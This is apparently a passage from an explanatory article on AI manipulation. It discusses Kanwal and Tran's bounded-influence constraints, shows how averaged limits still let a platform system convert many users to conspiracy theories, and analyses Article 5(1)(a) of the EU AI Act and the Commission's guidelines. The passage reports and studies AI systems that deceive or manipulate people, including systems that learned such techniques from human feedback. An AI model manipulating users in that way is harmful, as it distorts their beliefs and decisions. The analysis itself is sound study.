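- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

For bounded influence, they compare the person's average preferences at each step under the system's policy, π, and a baseline policy, π₀:

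Σ_t d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B, with each term at most δ_max.

Here d is a distance, B limits the total change and δ_max limits the gap at any one step.

Suppose Bob's natural state is 0, his influenced state is 1, and the baseline is inaction. If δ_max is 0.1, the system can't convert him with certainty, but it can convert him with a 10% chance because the constraint compares averages. On a platform with a million Bobs, it could turn 100,000 of them into conspiracy theorists.

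The same limit would apply to Diana's trainer, unless we used a human trainer as the baseline. A human trainer might have nudged her too, and then the AI's nudges would add little or no influence. Kanwal and Tran allow such a choice, and suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. The judgement that exercise is good for Diana would then enter the model through the choice of baseline.

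Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because once influenced, he approves of what happened to him. Epistemic integrity protects him better, because the conspiracy theories, if false, make his beliefs less accurate, whereas Diana needn't believe anything false to go for a run. But this constraint applies only to factual errors, so it wouldn't stop a system from converting Bob to an extreme moral view or frightening someone with carefully selected facts.

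The proposal is a theoretical sketch with no experiments, and it leaves the distances, limits and baselines for others to choose. Kanwal and Tran say that their five constraints aren't the only reasonable ones. They also warn that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing course involves addiction or violence, since intervening may then better protect that person's agency.

### The test in European law

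Lawmakers have had to choose a standard without waiting for this debate to end. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
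- This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition is counterfactual. For an individual, it corresponds to the probability of necessity, so an experiment would usually give only a range of values for it. But the article also covers groups, and a large average effect on a group is strong evidence that the condition is met.

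The European Commission interprets the article in its *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025), which aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission looks for a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. It draws on EU consumer law, where the question is how a practice would affect an average consumer. This makes the test easier to apply, since an experiment can show how people typically respond.

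The Commission also says the ban can apply even if the provider did not intend the manipulation. A system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that rewarded them, as in experiments by Williams and colleagues. The ban does not cover open persuasion that respects people's autonomy, even if it changes what they decide.

The law can therefore treat Bob and Diana differently. If a system deceived Bob and he then refused a medicine he needed, the ban could apply. Diana's trainer nudges her openly, and a workout is unlikely to harm her. But the article concerns decisions, so the ban would probably not cover a system that changed Bob's beliefs without affecting his actions.

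The Commission gives the example of a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The chatbot is allowed because the Commission doesn't regard any temporary discomfort from quitting as significant harm. If the chatbot works, some users quit who would otherwise have kept smoking, and a purely causal test would have banned that kind of change.
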